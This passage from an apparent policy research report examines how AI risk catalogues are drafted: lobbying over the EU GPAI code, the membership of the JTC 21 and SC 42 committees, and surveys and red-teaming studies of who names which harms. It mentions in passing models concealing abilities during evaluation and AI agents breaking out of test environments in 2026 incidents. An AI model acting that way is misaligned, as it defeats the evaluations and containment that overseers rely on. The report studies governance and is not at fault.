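The chairs gave two reasons. They wanted the main list to contain only risks specific to those capabilities, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had moved. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because a small, outdated model can treat job applicants unfairly but probably can't run a sophisticated cyberattack.

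The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties organisation, disputed both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among these models' risks, and that the Act treats both a model's reach and its capabilities as sources of systemic risk. It also cited research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that result holds generally, discrimination can increase with capability.

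CDT's answer to the second reason is harder to dismiss because it examines each of the other laws. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on whoever builds the system, who may have little influence over the underlying model. For example, a small firm that builds recruitment software on someone else's model must manage the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or instructions. If the model itself is biased, the firm may be able to do little about it, and the company that could fix the model has no equivalent duty.

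Moving the entry also weakened other parts of the code. Providers had to define an unacceptable level for each risk on the main list, but not for a risk they had decided not to assess. CDT noted that outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups added that the code would now be a poor model for a standard, because it included fundamental rights for information only. The equivalent in a standard would be a danger mentioned in an informative annex with no requirement attached.

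In the final text, the chairs partly reversed the earlier change. Providers must list possible risks under five headings, including fundamental rights, and the examples they are to draw on include non-discrimination. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk that providers consider. But a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the final text calls an essential characteristic. A provider can therefore consider discrimination, decide that it fails this test and assess it no further, whereas loss of control already counts as meeting the test under the code.

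Recital 110 mentions both discrimination and problems of control, so it can't explain why the chairs kept one and demoted the other.

### What companies, campaigners and researchers wanted

Much of what is known about company requests comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft each asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and refused to sign the code without significant changes. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobby paper in the German parliament's register, argued that the list should reflect risks that providers can effectively mitigate in the model itself.

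Companies did not all want the same thing, though. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face warned that work on the chosen risks would leave too little effort for risks better supported by recent evidence, and asked the chairs to reconsider the whole approach. It still objected to the third draft's main list, which no longer included discrimination.

Campaigners mostly asked the chairs to restore fundamental rights. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, objected that the third draft made it optional to assess discrimination, privacy violations and threats to democracy. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament told Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that it was "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow a law that legislators had agreed.

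Safety researchers had less reason to campaign for their main concern, since it was on the first list and one of their best-known colleagues chaired a working group. This makes it hard to measure their influence from the comments. If an independent expert persuades the other drafters to include a risk before the first draft appears, the public record doesn't show how that risk got onto the list.

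### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory complained mainly that providers could talk to the chairs in dedicated workshops. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half the reported list of invitees, while about 350 other organisations had no access. Sources told the investigators that the organisers had promised to share the minutes but did not.

Everyone else attended large online meetings. Participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or comment in a chat, only react with emojis. Civil society groups asked for their own workshop but got one only after the third draft. According to a participant from the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers told the groups at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

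Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* on a further complaint, to the European Ombudsman, about the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice. But a professor of public management told the investigators that ties to technology firms are not automatically a conflict of interest.

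As the work neared its end, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true of the membership as a whole. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. The Commission and the AI Office did not answer the investigators' questions before the investigation was published. Dawn reported that EU officials later rejected the claim that industry pressure had watered down the code. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records that some participants praised how inclusive the process was,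 but it also found that the speed of the process and the technical knowledge it demanded kept people out.

The workshops also had a practical purpose. The code is voluntary, so the drafters needed to know whether the companies could carry out its measures and would sign it. Providers know what a test costs, which is a reason to consult them about whether it is feasible. But that doesn't justify consulting them separately about which harms matter, because a rejected job applicant may know more about discrimination than they do.

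### The problem of attribution

Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be removed from the risk list, and it was gone in the next draft. Their request may well have helped, but there are at least three other explanations for the removal.

The second draft already listed the considerations the chairs had used to choose risks, including whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. Discrimination was always a doubtful fit for that criterion, and the chairs may simply have applied it more strictly. The AI Office, which gave them legal advice, may have pressed for this, since it noted in the same draft that all providers would need a uniform interpretation of systemic risk. Political pressure is another possibility. US Vice-President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that European regulation could kill the technology. A letter from the US government to the Commission is a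 less likely cause, because the press reported it only at the end of April, weeks after the third draft.

The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association, but it doesn't show that they influenced the chairs' text. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the chairs had used the same unusual wording.

It is more informative to check several requests from one paper than to pick the one that succeeded. The unsigned German lobby paper responds to the second draft, and five of its points are easy to compare with the third:

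| Point in the lobby paper | Third draft |
|---|---|
| List risks that providers can mitigate in the model | Partly met: discrimination became optional |
| Performance indicators distract companies from safety | The chairs removed all the indicators |
| Public reporting goes too far | Providers publish only what is necessary to assess and mitigate risks |
| Copyright checks should require only "reasonable efforts" | Met, according to Corporate Europe Observatory |
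| Mandatory third-party risk assessments contradict the Act | Not met: CDT found the requirement stronger than before |

Four of the five went at least partly the way the paper's author wanted. One would expect this if companies had influence, but also if the chairs had decided to shorten and simplify the text, which is how they described their work on the third draft. Other organisations made some of the same points, so even if all five had gone the author's way, that would not show that the paper had any effect.

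It is no easier to tell who caused a change when campaigners succeed. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, claimed credit for the fundamental-rights provisions in the final text. He and his colleagues had asked for such provisions, but so had CDT, CAIDP and the groups behind the joint letter. Any of them could have persuaded the chairs, or the chairs might have changed their minds on their own.

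The chairs warned in the second draft that some parts might be unchanged only because they had not reached them yet. So someone who asked for a new risk in November and didn't find it in December could not conclude that the chairs had refused.

The best evidence that comments changed the risk list is the chairs' explanation, in the March draft, for changing "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control". They said participants found the original label clearer. In the same draft, they extended the time for which providers must keep incident records from 12 months to 36 after several requests. They cited comments as the reason for both changes but did not name the commenters. For discrimination, they gave a legal reason and mentioned no requests.

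### NIST and the rule about evidence

NIST published a draft of its Generative AI Profile in April 2024 and the final text in July. Neither has an entry for loss of control. The two texts don't show whether nobody asked for one, whether NIST considered a request and refused it, or whether three months was too short to write a new entry. A researcher would need to look for any requests in the public comments and then for NIST's reasons for not acting on them.

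NIST and the EU code's drafters both drew on the interim *International AI Safety Report*, but they reached opposite results on loss of control. NIST required existing evidence of a risk, whereas the EU chairs considered whether major international reports recognised it. In the second draft, the chairs also invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific data is no reason to ignore a possible danger.

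The lists probably depended more on the rule for admitting risks than on which risks people had heard of. Hugging Face preferred risks with recent evidence, which was close to NIST's rule. If the EU chairs had adopted that preference, they might have dropped loss of control. Someone who wants to add a risk may therefore do better to challenge the rule than to ask for the entry. Adding loss of control to NIST's profile no longer requires challenging the rule, because the incidents of summer 2026 would let a revised version include it.

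### Catalogues that outsiders write for committees

Outside experts can write text that a committee could use, instead of waiting to comment on a draft. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) did this at the AI Standards Lab, with contributors from Vilnius University and Holtman Systems Research. Their large catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, lists sources of risk from general-purpose AI and measures for managing them, with descriptions and examples. They kept the entries neutral between regulatory frameworks so that committees anywhere could use them.

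Gipiškis and colleagues also avoided text that third parties own and put their catalogue in the public domain. A standards editor can't simply copy paragraphs from a journal article, because someone else owns the copyright, but an expert on a committee could paste an entry from this catalogue straight into a draft.

It is unclear whether any of the catalogue has entered JTC 21's risk-management standard. The free licence makes this harder to find out, because a committee can copy an entry without crediting anyone. A researcher could search the standard for distinctive phrases, but working groups usually rewrite what their members bring. Similar content would prove little, since the compilers describe much of their text as a summary of knowledge already in the literature, and a committee could have found the same risks in the same papers.

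The scopes also differ, since the Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems and the catalogue covers general-purpose AI. An entry on testing a system against attackers could suit both. An entry on a model that conceals its abilities during evaluation would be harder to fit into a standard for credit-scoring software, so a committee might leave it out even if every member thought it correct.

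*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international guide to AI risk management, into more specific guidance for developers of these models. Developers can use the profile immediately, without a committee's approval, but its use is voluntary. It also leaves the original documents unchanged, so a company that reads only those will miss what the profile adds.

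National comments could bring such material into JTC 21's standard during public enquiry, but the committee's answers to those comments are working documents that outsiders normally can't see. According to the European Commission's reply, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how transparently and inclusively these standards are made. Without the comments and answers, outsiders can't tell whether a new clause in the published standard came from a national body, a liaison organisation, the Commission's own review or the committee itself.

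### What better evidence would look like

Standards committees already use a suitable format, the disposition of comments, which is a table listing each comment with the commenter's name, the clause concerned, the proposed change, the reason for it, and the committee's decision. An accepted comment is stronger evidence that the commenter influenced the draft if no one else asked for the same change and earlier drafts had nothing similar.

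Records of refusals would be just as useful. An entry such as "rejected, outside the scope of the request" would show that a committee had considered loss of control and thought it had no mandate to deal with it. Sending more independent experts to the committee would not give it that mandate, but changing the Commission's request might.

The chairs' summaries of changes to the EU code are a partial substitute, since they give reasons but no names. The survey responses could fill in some of the rest. Participants rated each measure, so the AI Office could publish how many wanted discrimination on the main list and how many of those were model providers. If most participants wanted to keep it there, majority opinion would not explain the change, and the legal and lobbying explanations would become more likely.

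Even a complete table of written comments would leave out what people said in meetings. Google raised its concerns about the drafting process in a private meeting with the Commission, and providers had their own workshops with the chairs. A researcher would need the minutes to find out whether discrimination came up in those sessions before March 2025.

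## Records of who takes part in AI standards committees

Minutes could show who argued for or against a risk, but outsiders cannot get the minutes of JTC 21, the European AI committee, or even a list of its members and their employers. The three partial accounts of its membership available to them seem to conflict.

### Three accounts of one committee

The most detailed count comes from a critic of the process. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, the campaign group's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles. They added others whom colleagues clearly described as involved, and found a few more through conference pages and similar sources. This gave them 143 people:

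| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The campaigners combine the top two rows and report that 55% represent companies or consultancies. The last row is the remainder and probably includes public officials and staff of standards bodies.

The same month, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. The Commission acknowledged that industry was still the majority, but said it had no official figures yet.

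The third account comes from inside the committee. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, which sent members and experts a questionnaire in March 2025. ETUC (2025) describes the questionnaire as a way to gather statistics on diversity in the working groups. In February 2026, the European Commission cited the result that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission also stated that it still held no official statistics.

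### Why the accounts differ

How consultants are classified could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counts them with industry, since a consultant may be working for a technology company without having to declare it publicly. But a self-employed consultant might well describe herself as independent on a questionnaire. If everyone in the table's last row is either independent or from a public authority, the non-industry groups, without the consultants, make up 65 of the 143 people, or 45%. If just seven of the 24 consultants call themselves independent, the total rises to 72, slightly more than half.

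If the Commission's figure is right, the campaigners also missed at least 57 people. Industry's share of 200 members would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and about 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online. That view is doubtful, because committee work can help a consultant win clients but is much less useful to a civil servant.

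The questionnaire has the opposite problem, because people chose whether to answer and the Commission did not state how many did. If a committee had 110 members from industry and 90 others, and half of the others answered but only a third of the industry members, the others would make up 55% of the replies. People who think the committee is unbalanced probably have more reason to fill in a survey about inclusiveness. But a task group under a trade-union chair had no obvious motive to make the committee look better than it is. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check either possibility.

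The Commission's two statements are also hard to reconcile. The membership might have changed between January and March 2025, but the January statement was more likely an impression. Officials could not have checked it against the register, because the register shows only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

None of this contradicts the 9% figure for civil society. The Commission's "more than half" combines civil society with three other groups, so it could be true even with very few members from consumer or rights organisations. The figure also doesn't measure independence as this report defines it. A civil servant would normally count as independent, but an academic with company funding might not, and an "independent" consultant whose client has to comply with the standard would not.

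### From members to votes

Some of the national bodies that vote on the drafts publish the membership of the AI committees that shape their votes, which is better evidence than LinkedIn. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry makes up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society makes up 4% of the French committee and holds two of the 89 seats on the British one. The Dutch committee includes more branches of Philips than civil society organisations. These three countries are not a representative sample.

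A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and give very similar opinions, and then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. Counting countries would make one employer's view look like broad agreement.

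Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. A head of delegation must present the position their national body agreed on, so these employees could not simply speak for Microsoft. But people who take on the role usually have time to attend the debates that lead to that position.

Very little is known about countries with few experts. The questionnaire asked about nationality, but those results are also internal. One well-prepared company employee probably has more influence on a committee of four than on one of 52, because the other three members may not have read the draft. Some of the campaigners' sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to join national bodies in countries where the companies have no office. If so, this would affect small committees most, but the claim rests on unnamed sources.

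Even large committees may depend on a few people. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty members keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. In October 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC concentrated the drafting at JTC 21 further by asking for small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The full working groups would then see these drafts for information and final comments. The board also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a final vote if the enquiry vote was positive.

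The board's rule favours people who had the means to be active before. The board wanted to speed up standards that were badly late, and experienced drafters were an obvious choice. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to take their concerns into account. Readers can learn almost nothing about who sat in these groups from a headcount of 200 members.

### What makes it hard to take part

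Independent participants need a great deal of time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that consolidating feedback while attending meetings is a full-time job. A participant from another non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. The workload is heavy enough that JTC 21 produced a paper with tips on managing stress, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in spring 2025.

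Cost can also limit who takes part. Experts normally pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies usually charge a membership fee. These costs are minor for a multinational, but a small charity may have to choose between attending a committee meeting and doing its other work.

Newcomers also have to learn a complicated procedure that some company experts have used for twenty years. An independent expert may understand how people abuse a credit-scoring system but not know which clause to amend, or at which stage. The Commission says publicly funded stakeholder organisations still face difficulties including a lack of standardisation skills, the length and cost of the process, and the way standards bodies are governed.

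As quoted by the Commission, the code of conduct bars people from revealing other participants' identity or affiliation when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless the other person consents. Corporate Europe Observatory's shorter quotation leaves out these limits. One non-profit participant believed that the rules were broader and prevented any discussion of who was on the committee.

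The rule against sharing working documents outside the participating bodies probably hurts small organisations most. A company with registered experts in five countries can discuss a draft among its own staff, but a charity's only delegate can't show it to a fraud investigator and ask what is missing.

Stakeholder organisations at European level have no vote, so even if they persuade a working group, they depend on the national bodies to accept the result. Civil society participants told the campaigners that they were making a positive difference in the working groups. Dornier was more cautious, and said their effect would be clear only after the voting.

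### Grants and posts

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in standards work and public money to carry it out. The Commission reports these average annual grants, which cover all their standards work and not only AI:

| Organisation | Represents | Annual EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads Working Group 2 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
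| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and joins several working groups |

The four grants total about €4.2 million a year. The Commission also funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme and has paid for projects that recruit people from universities, small firms and societal organisations. Some rights groups that are not among the four grant recipients, including 5Rights and Equinet, also take part.

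According to a Commission evaluation, EU funding mostly covers what the four organisations spend on standards work. Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both could be right, because a grant can cover the cost of sending two experts but be too small to send ten.

The posts matter more than a count of seats would show. Working Group 2 is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and its leader, the convenor, has a large say in whether the group has reached consensus. This post gives Small Business Standards real power, and critics who object to companies holding such posts should accept that. ETUC's post is more clearly independent of industry, but it leads a task group on participation, which gives it no special say over what a risk standard covers.

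### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It argued that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the Commission must make sure that standards bodies write them openly. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients and the Commission to do more to balance the interests represented.

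Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make not only technical choices but "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the standards' content or for how CEN and CENELEC produce it. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

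The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the work in detail and pointed to the seven officials it had registered as observers. But it argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public had no overriding interest in seeing drafts or minutes. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

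Part of this defence has weakened since February, when no AI standard had legal effect, because EN 18286 has had it since October. The argument about minutes is unaffected, because the Commission treats them as preparatory papers, not part of the standard. In April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

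On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she also encouraged it to use the means it has to get those bodies to be more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later under a headline that mentioned only the request for more transparency.

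Both sides can cite this finding, which concerns the Commission's conduct. It does not show that JTC 21 is balanced or that the questionnaire is more accurate than the campaigners' count. The suggestions don't bind the Commission, so the committee's membership may remain as hard to establish as before.

Legislators could require more in the new European standardisation law proposed by the Commission, which Adach (2026) discusses in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the law would speed up the system and give smaller companies more representation. This could make committees less dependent on multinationals, but a small AI firm that has to comply is no more independent than a large one. ETUC had asked for a revision that strengthens balanced participation by all interests,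 including trade unions, and the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for more independent and participatory oversight.

### The argument from expertise

The Commission also told the Ombudsman why it would not apply the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said this rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems, so the committee would lose people who know how to turn a legal duty into a technical specification. It added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards.

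This is a good reason to have companies on the committee, and it applies to misuse and loss of control too. Engineers at AI companies are often the first to see a model do something dangerous, as the 2026 incidents showed. A committee without them might not hear about a near miss for months, if at all.

But a large number of company experts doesn't guarantee that the right ones are present. The companies that Corporate Europe Observatory names include Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models were involved in those incidents, though the researchers may have missed their representatives. Most of the European companies in the count had a single representative, and the companies' fields were as varied as telecoms and medical devices. An engineer who makes insulin pumps knows useful things about safety testing, but may know nothing about AI agents that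 break out of a test environment.

The argument also does not justify keeping affiliations private. An expert could take part just as well if everyone knew that she worked for Microsoft. The Commission said that any disclosure would first require a study of the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Publishing a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of the finished standards, though publishing drafts might.

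The Commission also says that more civil society experts take part on this committee than in work on other product-safety standards. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that enough of them take part. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, so this committee needs more expertise on rights than one that writes flammability standards for toys.

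### SC 42

There is less evidence on who takes part in SC 42, which compiles the use-case catalogue. Corporate Europe Observatory found no recent figures on participation in ISO and IEC work. It cites a study from 2004, 13 years before SC 42 was created, in which industry and consultants made up half of ISO participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. People active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that JTC 21 is more diverse and that large technology companies dominate at the international level.

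Leadership and editing posts are easier to check. When the campaigners looked, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and the leaders of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. The researchers found a named editor for seven of those ISO/IEC standards, and six of the seven editors represented companies. Much of the European text therefore began in a committee where independent participants are probably scarcer than in JTC 21.

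They also find it harder to attend meetings. ETUC has a formal link to SC 42, but none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter it coordinates could travel to the committee's meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they had to work from the meeting documents. At the time, SC 42's working group on use cases was preparing a new collection on people and AI systems working in teams, and a joint group on healthcare was planning another on generative AI. Both collections were at an early stage, when the compilers could easily add a suggested case.

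One expert who sits on both committees said that SC 42's definition of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against profit, and that nobody there challenged it until JTC 21 looked at it in the light of EU law. This might be because JTC 21 has different members, but the expert attributed it to the legal setting. If so, the same people may have read the definition more critically when they had a different task.

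### Seats, influence and cases

Even a complete membership list would not show who had influence. A Microsoft employee edited both ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard, and JTC 21's corresponding European work. The expert on both committees described a big push from large technology companies to adopt the international text. The push failed despite the editor's two posts. The Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead. The companies may still have benefited, since the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

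Membership lists are even less informative about reference cases, because they don't show who submitted what. Ireland, for instance, was one of the six countries behind the catalogue's early cases. A Microsoft employee has led Ireland's delegation to JTC 21, but the Irish cases were written for another committee years earlier, so we can't infer from this who wrote them. Knowing a contributor's employer also isn't enough to predict what they will submit. An academic may describe her own prototype and see no harm in it, while a company's security engineer may describe an attack he dealt with last month. To find out whether membership affects the catalogue, a researcher would need the contributor's name and employer for every submission, including those the compilers rejected.

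## Experiments on whether different people name different cases

In a survey, unlike in a standards committee, researchers know who wrote each answer. Several teams have asked people to name uses of AI and ways it could do harm, and some have compared different groups' answers.

### Lay people, users and developers

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) collected uses and harms from 295 people in the United States, recruited online to cover a wide range of ages and ethnic groups. The researchers described two imaginary technologies, one much like the chatbots of the time and one from five to ten years later, with expert knowledge and a connection to other devices. Participants listed tasks for each and picked the one they thought would change most. They then answered separate questions about the harm if people misused the system for that task and the harm if it worked badly.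 Three of the researchers sorted about a quarter of the answers into categories. GPT-4 sorted the rest, and its agreement with the human coders was moderate to substantial.

The uses look quite different from those in the ISO/IEC catalogue. About 46% of the tasks for the present-day technology concerned personal life, such as summarising email, and only 5% concerned work. The catalogue has more cases from manufacturing than from "work and life".

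Under 2% of the lay people answered that misuse would do no harm, while 42 of the 61 entries in the catalogue's 2019 draft named no societal concern. Lay people may well be more candid than contributors, since they had nothing to sell. But their question also assumed there would be harm, and they were paid to answer it. Both the people and the form differed, so the comparison can't show which explains the gap.

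Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, came closer to a fair test by giving three groups nearly the same task. Residents of EU countries each wrote a short story about how generative AI might harm the news environment in five years. The researchers removed stories that were off topic or probably written by a chatbot, which left 119: 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 43 by technology developers. Two of the researchers independently coded 30 stories to build a set of categories, and one then coded the rest.

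All three groups wrote about fake news, political consequences and job losses, but only the developers wrote about losing control over AI. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers' table marks only whether a group mentioned a harm, and a single story could account for the difference. The researchers also told each group to choose a main character from its own field, so the groups had different instructions as well as different members.

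A later study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), let 106 people in the US choose whether to write about good or bad effects of personal chatbots. Benefits to individuals appeared in 47 stories, harms to individuals in 40 and harms to society in 26. The researchers also checked whether nine facts about the writers, such as age, income and interest in AI, predicted which effects they wrote about. The only statistically significant association of the 18 they tested was that White participants wrote about bad effects more often. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18 tests, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

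*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers write about their own products, rather than what people say in surveys. It covered about 460,000 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining sections.

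The table shows how often each group named misuse and loss of control.

| Group | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 295 US lay people (Mun and colleagues) | 13% named manipulation of people, 4% help for criminals | 6% named human extinction, the nearest category |
| 35 news consumers (Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) | Yes, including manipulation | Nearly: people losing autonomy to machines |
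| 41 content creators (same study) | Yes, mainly fake news | No |
| 43 technology developers (same study) | Yes, including hacking | Yes, in a few stories at most |
| 106 US chatbot users (Kieslich and colleagues, 2024) | Some, such as spreading misinformation or cheating in exams | No category for it |
| Developers writing model cards (Rao and colleagues) | 4% of mentions | Under 1% of mentions |

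Every group named misuse, and loss of control was rare everywhere. Developers were the only group to name loss of control in the news study, but they almost never name it in model cards. These were different developers, but the tasks probably explain much of the gap. In the news study, developers had to imagine something going wrong, while those writing model cards were describing their own product to potential users.

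Rao and colleagues also compared the model cards with the risks researchers identified, as collected in the MIT repository, and with a database of 869 incidents. Misuse made up 17% of the researchers' risks and 22% of the incidents, so developers understate it. Judged by the incidents, they do not understate loss of control, since AI pursuing its own goals also accounted for under 1% of those. But the incidents run only to January 2025, more than a year before AI agents broke into real systems in the summer of 2026.

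### Safety experts

Studies of specialists mostly ask them to rate risks that someone else has listed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts using a ready-made set of risk categories. Such a survey can show how seriously experts take loss of control, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves. The choice of experts matters too, since 102 worked at universities and only nine at companies building the most advanced AI.

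The label "AI expert" is also too broad to predict much about someone's views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, some of whom were familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. Of these, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI system that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the topic. Learning about oversight may lead people to doubt this, but people who already doubt it also have more reason to read about oversight. Either way, a committee that fills an empty seat with an AI expert has a fair chance of getting someone who assumes AI systems can always be turned off and would see little need for a loss-of-control case.

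The public sometimes worries more than experts do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study in which US voters thought risks to society as a whole were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did.

### Who finds what in red-teaming

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail, so participants have to produce a harm, not just name one. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, compared similar-sized samples of conversations from several exercises. The researchers labelled one group of conversations as requests for help with malicious acts. This group included 797 of 3,767 conversations (21%) from an Anthropic exercise, and 39 of 3,976 (1%) from their own. But their red-teamers had instructions to make the model break particular rules, with a focus on hate speech and stereotypes, and over a quarter of their conversations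 fell into a group about bias against women and ethnic minorities.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of instructions more directly. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each to the same AI attacker. By their estimate, a typical change in the kind of risk named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. They conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms its instructions never mentioned. The attackers were AI models, though, and people might depart from their instructions more readily.

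There is also evidence that results depend on who takes part. *STAR* used raters from the group under attack and found that they gave more sensitive ratings of harm. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had missed. In its own study, 20 graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a common prejudice, tried to make chatbots express it. They drew on discrimination they had experienced to decide what to ask. The study had no comparison group of outsiders, who might have found the same things. The work also caused some participants stress, and the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

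This is a good reason for a standards committee to invite people whom AI has harmed, and to pay and support them. Inviting affected people helps less with loss of control, which very few people have experienced. The closest thing to an affected group is probably the engineers who ran the tests that went wrong in 2026, and most of them work for AI developers.

### Changing the form

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, kept the template the same and varied what people did before filling it in. Their 45 participants described the benefits and harms of a health product. One group started straight away, another first read short stories about such products, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms into 17 types and measured how evenly the answers were spread, using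 entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall under type i. If people name n types equally often, H is log₂ n, so 2^H converts H into an equivalent number of equally common types. H was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with discussion, which correspond to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

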